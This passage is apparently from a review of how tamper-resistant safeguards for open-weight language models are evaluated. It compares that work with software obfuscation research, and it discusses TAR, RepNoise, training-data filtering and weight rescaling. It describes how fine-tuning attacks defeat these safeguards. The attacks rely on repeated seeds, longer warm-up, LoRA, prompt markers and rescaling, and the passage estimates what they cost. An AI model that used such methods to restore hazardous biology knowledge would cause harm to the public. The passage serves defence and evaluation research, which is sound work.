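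Limiting the threat model doesn't help readers if the headline claim omits the limits. The abstract of the TAR paper states that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". The tests support only the narrower claim that most 500-step attacks fail when their settings are close to those TAR trained against. That result is still worthwhile, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which claim is true.

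### Layered protections

If each protection blocks only some routes of attack, it makes sense to combine several, as makers of commercial obfuscators recommend. Researchers rarely test such combinations. About 72% of the survey's goodware papers used three protections or fewer, and those that used several mostly applied them to separate copies of a program to compare them.

Combining protections from different stages of building a program is especially promising. An obfuscator that works on source code can hide the program's logic and make the code it adds resemble the rest, while one that works on the finished machine code can break the conventions that disassemblers rely on. Of 194 goodware papers on software compiled to machine code, only nine combined protections from different stages. Convenient tools seem to make combined protections more common in tests. Tigress, which can add other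 protections to virtualisation, became available around 2015, and only two of the 25 papers that used it for virtualisation tested virtualisation alone.

TAR, a defence for language models, is also layered. It combines an initial safeguard with training against simulated attacks, and Tamirisa and colleagues measured what each part adds. The table gives accuracy on general-knowledge questions from MMLU and on biology questions from WMDP.

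| Version | MMLU | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attacks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The initial safeguard keeps the knowledge from people who simply ask, and the simulated attacks provide nearly all the resistance to fine-tuning. Without the initial safeguard, the model's average score after attacks is as low as that of the full defence, but an attacker would do better to ask the questions without fine-tuning the model, which then answers 47.3% of them correctly.

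Separate safeguards can also reinforce each other. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tests data filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, reports "useful synergies" between filtering and safeguards that developers add after the main training. This makes sense because an attacker who removes the model's refusals still has to supply the knowledge that was filtered out. Two safeguards that both depend on the model recognising a harmful request are less promising together, because one attack may disable both.

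Kuo and colleagues layered defences more directly. They took defences that had failed against training-free attacks and added a training objective aimed at one of those attacks. This lowered the attacks' success rates by 10% to 20%. The extra layer helps, but an attack that had succeeded more than 90% of the time would still succeed most of the time.

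## How attacker effort is measured

If a protection is meant to make attacks take more effort, its evaluation should measure that effort. For software, the most useful unit is probably the working time of a skilled person, but obfuscation researchers have rarely measured it. Researchers who test language models mostly count training updates, which are easy to count but a poor guide to the effort an attack takes. The number of updates an attack needs can also differ greatly between two models that behave identically.

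### People attacking programs

About 20 of the 571 papers in the survey by De Sutter and colleagues report experiments in which people protected or attacked software. Of the 248 goodware papers that implemented an obfuscation, 15 measured human effort or success, and 20 measured how long an automated attack took. Code-complexity scores were much more common.

Code complexity scores are a weak proxy for attacker effort. One widely used score, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of decisions in a program plus one. If a developer adds 300 opaque predicates built on the same formula, the score rises by 300. But an attacker who recognises the formula can write one script that removes them all, so the last 299 add almost no work.

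Experiments with people avoid this problem but have others. Typically, students spend between one and four hours on small programs. The largest experiment had 87 bachelor's and master's students, who worked for two hours. About half of the papers compared protected programs with unprotected ones, which shows how much a protection slows people down. But a trick that delays a student by an hour may delay a professional who has seen it before by only a few minutes. De Sutter and colleagues consider it an open question whether such results apply to real attacks.

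Only three of the experiments involved professional security experts, and only five papers describe experiments that lasted a working day or longer. Few research groups can afford to hire professionals for several days.

The longest experiment was a 30-day study by Ceccato and colleagues, published in 2017 and, in an extended version, in 2019. Six professional security experts attacked three real mobile programs with seven, eight and nine layered protections, while most other experiments used one or two. The extended version adds a seventh participant and five toy programs with up to three protections each.

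This is probably the closest that any of the experiments came to a real attack. However, the experiment's 30-day length may be quite different from the hours the experts worked. The survey's table also lists no unprotected version of the programs. Without one, the study can show what experts try against layered protections and whether they succeed, but not how much time the protections added. None of the other papers with experiments of a working day or more has an unprotected version listed either. The experiments that do have a proper comparison are short and were mostly done with students.

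### Updates, examples and tokens

A fine-tuning attack on a language model is easier to describe in numbers. Each update uses a batch of examples, and each example is a piece of text made up of tokens (words or fragments of words), so

tokens processed = updates × examples per update × tokens per example

A paper that gives only the number of updates leaves out the number of examples per update and the number of tokens per example, which both vary a lot. For instance, 10,000 updates, each on 16 examples of 2,048 tokens, process about 328 million tokens. *Deep Ignorance* lists the largest number of updates and the largest number of examples per update that each earlier study used when trying to get hazardous biological knowledge out of protected models. The last column below multiplies the two. The result is an upper limit because a study's two maximums may come from different experiments.

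| Study | Different examples | Updates | Examples per update | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 1,570 | 4 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 80,000 | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

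Łucki and colleagues ran up to six times as many updates as Tamirisa and colleagues but processed less than a twentieth as many examples. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used 20 times as many updates as those on TAR but only two and a half times as many examples.

The number of different examples also matters because an attacker has to find or write each one, whereas running the same thousand examples through a model ten times takes only some extra computing. Finding examples is probably hardest when the model lacks the knowledge altogether.

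Computing time reflects the size of the model, since updating a model with 70 billion parameters takes about ten times as much arithmetic as updating one with 7 billion. Money also reflects hardware prices, and is the easiest unit for a developer to compare with an attacker's likely budget. But both are usually given for a single run, and an attacker who tries 40 settings, as in TamperBench, needs the time and money for all 40. None of these units includes the hours a person spends preparing the data and getting the software to work.

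### What designers and outsiders report

Only a successful attack shows how many updates are enough to break a defence. If an attack fails after 200 updates, that particular attack needs more, but a better one might need ten. Designers mostly report failed attacks, so their numbers measure how long a defence lasted against the attacks they tried. Tests by researchers who did not design the defence tend to produce much lower numbers.

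RepNoise's designers tested it against up to 10,000 harmful examples, but Qi and colleagues needed only 100 harmless ones to defeat it. *Deep Ignorance* states that attackers could consistently undo existing defences within several hundred updates or fewer, citing nine earlier papers, several of them second-party tests.

*Deep Ignorance* claims that its own defence, data filtering, withstands 10,000 updates. This doesn't contradict the much lower numbers, because those come from defences that developers add to a finished model. But the 10,000 figure also comes from the defence's own designers.

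### Filtering in *Deep Ignorance*

The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats from the training data for the others. The models were otherwise alike, so comparing them shows the effect of the filtering. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss has no such comparison because OpenAI did not release an unfiltered version.

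The filter had two stages. To build the first, a language model extracted specialised terms from papers on hazardous biology, and the team kept 6,178 of them. The first stage flagged any training document with two or more of these terms. On labelled test documents, it caught about 98% of the relevant ones, but in the broader of two tests more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the flagged documents to discard.

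The team compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5%. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

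The team had to fix the test before measuring the effect. Always picking the longest answer on WMDP's biology questions gets 46% of them right, well above chance. The team dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other language models all answered them correctly when shown only the answer options. It also used a harder format in which the model rates how likely each answer is on its own, without being shown the other options.

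On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities hardly changed. On MMLU, for example, the weakly filtered model scored 44.7% and the unfiltered one 45.7%.

The filter therefore lowered the multiple-choice score by only about nine points. The unfiltered model had learned little biology, because the team stopped training it once it answered half of the original WMDP questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scores 64.6% on the same 868 questions. Filtering might have a larger effect on a model that would otherwise have learned more, but filtering thoroughly enough might also be harder.

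### The attacks on the filtered models

The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using 24,453 scientific papers that Li and colleagues had collected for WMDP. Each of four runs went through the papers twice, for a total of about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 updates. Two runs adjusted every weight and two used LoRA.

The filtered models resisted attacks better than the unfiltered model and models protected by circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting). Filtering beat the other defences tested by more than a factor of ten. This comparison is fairer than one across papers because every model faced the same attacks. It did not include TAR, because TAR took a lot of compute and was hard to train reliably.

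The only exception was an attack that altered the models' activations. It worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but failed in the harder format, so the team suspects that the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions and still lacked the knowledge.

In a second experiment, fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This is perhaps the paper's best evidence that the two safeguards work differently, because one would expect this result if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering keeps the model from learning it. A developer who adapts a filtered model for an innocent purpose is also unlikely to weaken the safeguard by accident.

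Filtering doesn't stop a model from using knowledge supplied in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the supplied abstracts defeated every defence the team tried. The danger is somewhat limited because an attacker who can find the right paper could also read it without the model. A model could still help someone who can't follow a difficult paper by explaining it.

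Filtering training text also seems to work much better for knowledge than for behaviour. The team attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained, one of them on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. That model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the other, and it was more vulnerable to prompts that included several examples of harmful answers. This is probably because complying with a request or insulting someone requires no rare facts, so a model can learn such behaviour from text that looks innocent.

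Besides filtering the training data, the team tried adding versions of the hazardous papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to be wrong. This seemed to slow the attacks a little on multiple-choice questions, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on the other tests. One explanation is that the false papers still taught the models how biology answers usually sound.

Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern across other studies. Removing an entire field of science or engineering from the training data appears to create a durable safeguard, while removing a narrower scientific topic or a simple tendency such as toxicity does not. They also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need more thorough filtering. This question matters because the best open-weight models are now hundreds of times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

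Despite these limits, filtering training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model, according to a list of research priorities that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up with more than 100 contributors.

### What 10,000 updates cost

Ten thousand updates may sound like a lot, but the computing is cheap. A common rule for the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

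operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each parameter and token, the computer needs about two operations to run the text through the model and four to work out how to change the weights. For 300 million tokens this gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A modern AI processor that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 31,000 seconds, or just under nine hours.

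*Deep Ignorance* reports about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. If that is the time for one attack, the attack took about four times as long as estimated. The estimate is still realistic for well-tuned software. When the team originally trained its models, each processor averaged 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, although a memory-saving technique raised the factor in the formula from 6 to 8.3. At that speed, the attack would again take a little under nine processor-hours.

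Rental prices vary, but even at an assumed $10 per processor-hour, a 34-hour run would cost $340, and forty runs with different settings would cost $13,600. The original training used about 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack, so an attacker who could afford the attack would still be far from able to build a comparable model from scratch.

The team does not claim that 10,000 updates are a serious obstacle, because anyone able to run 100 almost certainly has the computing power and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra would cost very little. It expects good data to be the bottleneck. From the cost of creating WMDP, it estimates that collecting comparable text could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time.

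This argument is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it. The team gave its simulated attacker the finished collection of papers for free, and it admits that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to the attack's success. A rougher collection might do nearly as well. The papers in WMDP's collection had already been published, so most of the work was in choosing them, and a capable language model might now do much of that. The team also notes that dangerous instructions may be far harder to obtain than the proxy material it used. An attack could therefore cost a few hundred dollars or many thousands, depending almost entirely on the data.

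### The area under the curve

Most evaluations test a model before an attack and again at the end. Two defences can then get the same result even though one collapsed almost at once and the other held out nearly to the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, try to include the time in between. They fine-tune each model for 500 updates, stop every 100 updates to test it, and calculate

score at update t = safety(t) × capability(t)

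Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score is the product of the two, so a model can't score high by being safe but useless. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the curve of this score plotted against the number of updates. The published values are all below 1, so they are evidently the area divided by the length of the run, which is the average score.

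Suppose two models start with 30% accuracy on the biology questions and end with 70% after 500 updates, while their capability stays at 0.6. Both scores fall from 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so a test at the end would rate the models equal. Their average scores over the 500 updates can still differ. If model A's accuracy stays at 30% through update 400 and reaches 70% by update 500, its average is 0.40. If model B's accuracy has already reached 70% by update 100, its average is 0.20.

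Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models, three of them with tamper defences:

| Model | Tamper defence | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training, the most successful defence, disturbs a model's activations during training so that the model learns to behave well despite the disturbance. The table omits five undefended models with scores between 0.19 and 0.32. A model without a tamper defence came first and TAR came last.

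TAR's low score probably reflects the damage that other tests of it had found. Its average safety was 0.917, so it got only about 8% of the biology questions right. That is far below chance, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its average capability was only 0.144. Damage to a model can raise its score through safety and lower it through capability, and for TAR the capability effect was larger.

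Phi-3-Mini is at the other end of the table, with a high score that Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest may come from its carefully made training data. That would fit the results of *Deep Ignorance*, but the score isn't enough to confirm it. A model that does poorly on biology and well on other subjects gets a high score whether or not it resists attacks. To find out whether it resists them, one would have to compare its scores with and without an attack.

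Small differences also mean little, because each test had only 100 questions and a single accuracy figure can easily be off by five percentage points. Latent adversarial training leads the undefended Llama model by 0.005, and the undefended model is from a slightly later version of Llama.

The average is useful for comparing how quickly defences fail, but less useful for estimating danger, because an attacker can save a copy of the model at every stage and keep the most harmful one that still works. Model A's only advantage over model B against such an attacker is that it requires 300 or 400 more updates, which take a few minutes or hours of computing.

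### Identical behaviour, different recovery times

Measuring attacker effort in updates assumes that the number of updates reflects something about the model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this number can depend heavily on how the developer represents the weights. Domenic Rosati was also the first author of the RepNoise paper.

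One measure of attacker effort is recovery time, the smallest number of updates after which the model's average error on the attacker's data falls to a chosen threshold. Recovery time is specific to a particular attack, including its optimiser and learning rate.

If a model has two weights, a and b, and outputs their product, it outputs 1 both when a = 1 and b = 1 and when a = 10 and b = 0.1. Someone who could only use these two versions of the model, without seeing the weights, could not tell them apart.

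Now an attacker wants the output to be 2 and uses ordinary gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to how strongly it affects the error. A small change to a changes the output by b times as much, and a small change to b changes it by a times as much. With a learning rate of 0.001 and an initial error of 1, the first update adds 0.001 × b to a, and 0.001 × a to b:

| Starting weights | Weights after one update | Output after one update |
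|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.001, 1.001) | 1.002 |
| (10, 0.1) | (10.0001, 0.11) | 1.100 |

After the first update, the second model's output has moved 50 times as far as the first's, because the first movement is proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first model and 100.01 for the second. The attacker needs about 735 updates to bring the first model's output to 1.9, but only 22 for the second.

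An attacker could also speed up the first model's recovery by raising the learning rate. At 0.05, about 14 updates would be enough, but the same rate would make the second model overshoot wildly. Much of the difference in recovery time therefore arises because the two models need different learning rates, and an attacker who searches over learning rates will remove much of that difference.

The result also depends on the optimiser. Adam, which many people use to train language models, initially moves every weight by about the same amount, regardless of how strongly that weight affects the error. After one Adam update, the second model's output would have moved only about five times as far as the first's.

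Large language models contain pairs of weights that affect the output only through their product. Anyone with the weights can multiply one weight in a pair and divide the other by the same number, in a single pass through the file and without any training. Apart from rounding, this doesn't change the model's outputs.

### What removing information can guarantee

Deeb and Roger defined successful removal as zero mutual information, meaning that the weights contain no information about the answer. Rosati and colleagues prove that removal in this sense does not guarantee a long recovery time, which matters for both unlearning and data filtering.

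The argument begins with rescaling, which doesn't change the amount of information in a model. A guarantee based only on that amount must therefore be the same for every rescaled version, including the one that recovers fastest. This alone wouldn't rule out a useful guarantee, because even the fastest version might recover slowly.

In an example built to recover as fast as possible, the input x is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is x. The model's output is c × x, and the developer releases it with c = 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker trains the model on any set of examples with a learning rate of 1, and a single update changes c from 0 to 1, which makes every answer correct. Therefore, no guarantee based on information alone can be higher than one update.

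The same example applies to filtering. A developer could use only safe data to train a model that has other, useful weights, and leave c unchanged. The model would still recover in one update, even though no harmful example had influenced it.

Gradient descent can also fail to restore a model that contains zero information. If the output is a × b × x and the developer releases the model with a = 0 and b = 1, one update again restores it. If both weights are 0, changing either one alone doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes them. The two models have the same outputs and contain the same information.

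The example is very simple, and its input nearly reveals the answer. A real model that has never seen any virology can't learn the subject in one update. Rosati and colleagues accept that unlearning and filtering can still slow attacks. Their proof shows that a developer who wants a guarantee has to establish something about how the model changes during an attack, and can't rely on measuring the information in the released weights.

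They also looked for the effect in small language models. They trained BERT-Tiny to sort news articles by topic, then removed its ability to recognise two of the topics. Restoring that ability took 280 updates before rescaling and 25 after, although rescaling did not change the model's outputs. In both cases they tried three learning rates and used the one that restored the ability fastest. This makes a badly chosen learning rate a less likely explanation, though three is a small number to try. This comparison also comes from only one run for each version.

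In another experiment, the researchers made an output layer whose released outputs contained no information, then shrank a set of frozen weights in it. The model typically recovered after one update at the original scale, but it took 306 updates at a fiftieth of that scale. They show that a suitably higher learning rate would have restored the original speed exactly, so anyone testing with one fixed learning rate would have mistaken a change of scale for a strong defence.

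### The *Deep Ignorance* models again

Rosati and colleagues then applied rescaling to two models from *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered one and the strongly filtered one. They fine-tuned both on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions for 293 updates and held out another 100 for testing. They also made an easier-to-train version of the filtered model and a harder-to-train version of the unfiltered model. The table gives averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives the median.

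| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling erased the advantage of filtering, as measured on the training questions. The rescaled filtered model learned them as well and as quickly as the original unfiltered one, while the rescaled unfiltered model needed more updates than the original filtered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model is rather close to obfuscation in the software sense, since it makes the model harder to change without altering its behavior.

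The new questions are the better test, because a model can memorise answers it has trained on. On the new questions, the filtered model trailed the unfiltered one by 14.7 points before rescaling and by 6 points afterwards. With three runs and 100 questions, the remaining gap might be due to chance or to a real effect of filtering.

In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the tamper-resistance in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning a result of how the weights were written down. Their results don't support a claim that strong. Their attack lasted 293 updates, compared with 10,000 in the original study. It also trained the models directly on exam questions with answers, while the original attack used scientific papers, and a filtered model might catch up quickly on one task and slowly on the other. They also used a single learning rate for all four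 models. A search over learning rates might have helped the original filtered model without any rescaling, or helped the unfiltered model more and widened the gap again.

Still, the experiment changes how to read the original result. *Deep Ignorance* attacked each model only in the form in which it was trained, but a real attacker has no reason to keep the model in that form. A fairer comparison would let the attacker rescale each model and tune the learning rate for it, then count the updates in the fastest successful attack. Rescaling adds almost nothing to the attacker's effort.

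## Whether results can be reproduced

If an attack removes a safeguard in one laboratory, it should remove the same safeguard in another. Researchers can check this in several ways, and the word "reproducible" is often used for all of them without distinction. They can re-run the original test with the same code, data and settings, and see whether the numbers match. They can repeat the test with different random seeds, which are the numbers from which a program generates its random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Or they can write their own code from the published description and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

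Suppose a designer tests a defence with one seed, and the attack happens to fail. Anyone who re-runs the code with that seed will get exactly the same result. This confirms that the designer reported the result accurately, but it is very weak evidence that the defence works.

### What obfuscation papers leave out

To repeat a test of an obfuscator, a researcher needs the same versions of the test programs, obfuscator, compiler and attack tools. De Sutter and colleagues counted how often papers name the versions. Of the 63 papers that used the disassembler IDA Pro, 14 gave its version, as did 8 of the 37 that used the obfuscator Tigress, about 22% in each case. Reporting for Tigress is slowly improving, with 5 of 18 papers from 2020 to 2022 giving a version. Reporting is worst for VirusTotal, an online service that runs a file through many malware scanners. The scanners change all the time,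 so a result means little without a date, but only 2 of 24 papers gave one.

Failing to name the compiler is a more serious gap. Of 202 goodware papers on software that compiles to machine code, 91 (45%) omitted it. An optimising compiler rewrites code heavily and may detect a simple opaque predicate and delete its decoy branch. In four of the surveyed papers, researchers used the gcc compiler as an attack tool to undo obfuscation in source code. A paper that omits the compiler and its settings may therefore leave out something that weakened the protection before any attack began.

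Seeds matter because many obfuscators make random choices, such as where in a program to insert a decoy. One seed may put the decoys in code that runs constantly, and another in code that hardly ever runs. About 40% of goodware obfuscation papers and close to 70% of malware obfuscation papers did not vary the settings or the seed. Nearly all of the goodware papers in this group compared at most one protected copy of each program with the original. The real figures are probably higher, because the survey counts versions per program. A paper that applies two different protections once each has three versions, including the original, even if it never changes a seed.

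The survey doesn't count independent implementations, and its closest measure is how many papers share tools. The 571 papers used 768 tools, of which 532 (69%, though the survey prints 74%) appear in only one paper and only 39 appear in five or more. Of the 37 papers that used Tigress, 34 have no connection to its developers, while 18 of the 24 that used Diablo, a tool for rewriting compiled programs, came from the team that built it. Outsiders who use a tool may notice faults that its makers missed, but they are still running the same code, so even Tigress's wide use isn't independent confirmation.

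The obstacle to reproducing results for commercial obfuscators is often legal. De Sutter and colleagues report that vendors use licence terms to stop independent researchers from testing their products and publishing the results.

### RepNoise and TAR

In a 2025 conference paper, Qi and colleagues applied all three checks to RepNoise and TAR, two defences for language models. They chose these defences because their designers had defined the attacker clearly and stated what would count as failure. They attacked the models the designers had released, mostly using attacks that the designers claimed the defences could withstand.

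RepNoise is short for "representation noising". It trains a model to minimise

error on ordinary text − α × error on harmful text + β × distance from noise

Here "error" is the model's prediction error, and α and β set how much each goal counts. Minimising the sum keeps the model good at ordinary text and makes it bad at predicting harmful answers. The last term compares the model's activations on harmful text with random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and shrinks as the two become harder to tell apart. RepNoise does this at every layer. The hope is that if harmful text produces only noise inside the model, fine-tuning will have no useful information to work with.

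RepNoise's designers applied it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples (2,500 updates of four examples each). They used learning rates of 0.00003, 0.00006 and 0.00008, and acknowledged that high enough rates would break the defence.

Tamirisa and colleagues made a bolder claim for TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. In the first version of their paper, they reported tests against 28 attacks and resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps.

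### Five runs instead of one

The code for testing RepNoise involved no randomness. It always presented the training examples in the same order, and the attacked model always chose the most probable next word. When Qi and colleagues ran the code unchanged, they reproduced the published results.

They then shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different seeds, changing nothing else. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, so RepNoise's designers had reported a real result. But results varied widely between runs, and an attacker could get a much more harmful model by repeating the attack with different seeds.

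Qi and colleagues repeated three of the TAR designers' own attacks on the second released version of the model. Each attack adjusted all the weights over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25% and the undefended model scores about 71%. Warm-up means starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it gradually.

| Attack | Published result | Best of five runs |
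|---|---|---|
| 32 examples per update | Near chance | Over 60% |
| 64 examples per update | About 45% | Over 60% |
| 64 examples per update, 30 steps of warm-up | Near chance | Over 60% |

Here too, the published results fell within the range of the five runs. Someone who checked TAR by changing the seed in the official code might not have discovered this. The code asked for shuffled data but then passed it to a software library that could put the examples back in a fixed order and replace the user's seed with its own, so five runs with different seeds could have used the same order. Qi and colleagues avoided the problem by shuffling the data before the library received it.

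Reporting too few runs is therefore a recurring pitfall in tests of tamper-resistance. In both cases, repeating the designers' attacks was enough to show that they could break the defence.

### Different training code

Next, Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' training programs with a standard one from Hugging Face, whose open-source libraries many researchers use to train language models. They kept the same models, learning rates and data. The attacks on RepNoise became more successful and more consistent, and left the model about as harmful as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also generally became stronger and more consistent.

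One likely reason is a fault in the RepNoise test. Training programs add filler to short examples so that every example in a batch has the same length, and they normally ignore the filler when calculating the error. The RepNoise code included both the filler and the text of the questions in that calculation. Part of each update in the simulated attack therefore trained the model to predict filler, which probably made the attack weaker than one with the same settings would normally be.

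Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to the training program, but some of it may come from how the two sets of code selected words. Their own code sampled the attacked RepNoise model's words with some randomness, while the official code always took the most probable word.

Qi and colleagues found two further faults in RepNoise's data. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data the designers had used to train and attack the defence. It is hard to say whether this helped the defence or the attack, since both had trained on test questions. The source data also contained repeated questions with conflicting safety labels, and the designers had picked out harmful examples without resolving the conflicts. Qi and colleagues built new sets with no overlap, using 4,986 examples for the attack and 699 questions for the test. The RepNoise model did no better than the undefended one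 on these either, so the overlap does not explain why the defence failed.

Qi and colleagues implemented the attacks independently but used the released weights, so they did not reimplement the defences. Hossain and colleagues later ported TAR into TamperBench and applied it to three models. TAR had a small effect on one and none on the other two.

### Small changes to the attack

One of TAR's original attacks used 30 steps of warm-up and then a constant learning rate. Qi and colleagues changed it to 100 steps of warm-up and then a gradually decreasing learning rate. The original attack's results varied a lot between seeds, and it sometimes failed. The modified attack largely restored the model's biology score every time, even with the designers' own training code. Qi and colleagues estimate that both attacks take about the same amount of computation.

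Qi and colleagues arrived at the longer warm-up by examining how earlier attacks failed. When an attacker starts fine-tuning a TAR model, the calculated corrections to the weights are enormous for the first few steps, and the model's error rises sharply. They suspect that these first updates damage the model so badly that the attack may never recover. A longer warm-up makes the first updates much smaller, and with it the error fell smoothly towards zero.

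This suggests that TAR's resistance may come largely from making the start of training unstable, a problem that people who train language models know several ways to fix. Warm-up is so common that an attacker might use it without knowing anything about TAR. The same instability can make a defence's results erratic across seeds. If an attack succeeds only when training stays stable for the first few steps, the outcome may depend on which examples come first.

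Tamirisa and colleagues had already found that one of their 28 attacks largely broke the safeguard. It differed from another attack only in using LoRA instead of adjusting all the weights. Qi and colleagues got the same result.

### Prompt formats and the two TAR models

Even with the same weights, the score can depend on how the tester words the prompt. The version of TAR matters here. Version 1 is the first released biology model, and version 2 was trained on data the designers had corrected.

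Qi and colleagues tested both models on WMDP's biology questions in four formats. They presented the questions either plain or in Llama 3's chat format, which marks the question as coming from a user, and either with or without a marker for the start of the text. In each format, they took as the answer whichever of A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability.

| Format | No defence | TAR version 1 | TAR version 2 |
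|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.1% | 24.0% | 28.1% |
| Plain question, start marker | 73.2% | 39.8% | 24.3% |
| Chat format | 56.5% | 30.0% | 25.1% |
| Chat format, start marker | 50.2% | 35.4% | 25.1% |

Adding one invisible marker, without any fine-tuning, raised version 1's score from chance to almost 40%. The undefended model's score fell in the chat format because models tend to reply in full sentences there, so the first word is often not a letter. For the same reason, version 1 scored even higher, at more than 45%, when Qi and colleagues graded its complete replies. Version 2 stayed near chance throughout, so the designers' correction worked on this point.

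Version 2 is still very sensitive to the marker on other subjects. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it solved 21.1% without the marker and none with it. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 24.9% without the marker and 0.2% with it. Adding the marker changed the undefended model's scores on these two tests by less than two points. Two teams could therefore test the same file and disagree about whether TAR leaves a model able to program at all. When comparing the defences' side effects, Qi and colleagues reported whichever format gave the better score, which favours TAR.

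The marker might also explain why teams have reported such different conversation scores for TAR. Version 2 scored 5.3 out of 10 with the marker and 2.3 without it. Che and colleagues found that TAR made a model nearly unable to converse. A missing marker could produce a result like that, though that team may have used a different version of the model.

Results are hard to reproduce when a paper reports testing "TAR" without naming the version and the prompt format. Much the same problem arises when a paper reports using Tigress with default settings.

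### How the designers responded

Qi and colleagues consulted the designers of RepNoise and TAR to confirm that they had reproduced the methods correctly. They reported results for version 2 by default because TAR's designers asked them to. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, gave feedback on their draft. In 2026, Rosati and others showed that the time needed to undo a safeguard can depend on how the developer writes down the weights, which is a broader reason to distrust a single test.

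Tamirisa and colleagues also revised their paper. They now claim resistance to "hundreds" of steps instead of "thousands", and report 26 attacks instead of 28. The usual attack now lasts 500 steps. They ran each attack three times with different seeds and averaged the results. They cite Qi and colleagues in the revision and thank five of them for discussions, so Qi and colleagues' findings may well have prompted some of these changes.

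TAR's average biology score after attacks rose from 31.3% in the first version of the paper to 35.2% in the revision. The scores before any attack, 24.0% and 28.1%, match those that Qi and colleagues measured for versions 1 and 2, so the revision probably tests a different model as well. Other methods also looked worse in the revised tests, with RMU's average rising from 57.7% to 64.9%. TAR's lead over RMU therefore grew from 26.4 to 29.7 percentage points, and the revised results still support the claim that TAR beats earlier methods on these tests.

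The 1,000-step attacks of Qi and colleagues contradict the original claim, which covered as many as 5,000 steps, but strictly speaking they don't contradict a claim about 500 steps.

### Why an average over seeds misleads

Averaging over three seeds is better than reporting one run, but it hides the best result just as an average over different attacks does. Suppose an attack restores a model's score to 65% in one run out of five and leaves it at 28% in the other four. The average is

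0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 28% = 35.4%

which looks like a fairly successful defence. No run actually ends at 35.4%, though, and an attacker can discard the failures and keep the success. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.2 and ten tries, that is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 1 − 0.107, or about 89%.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
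|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

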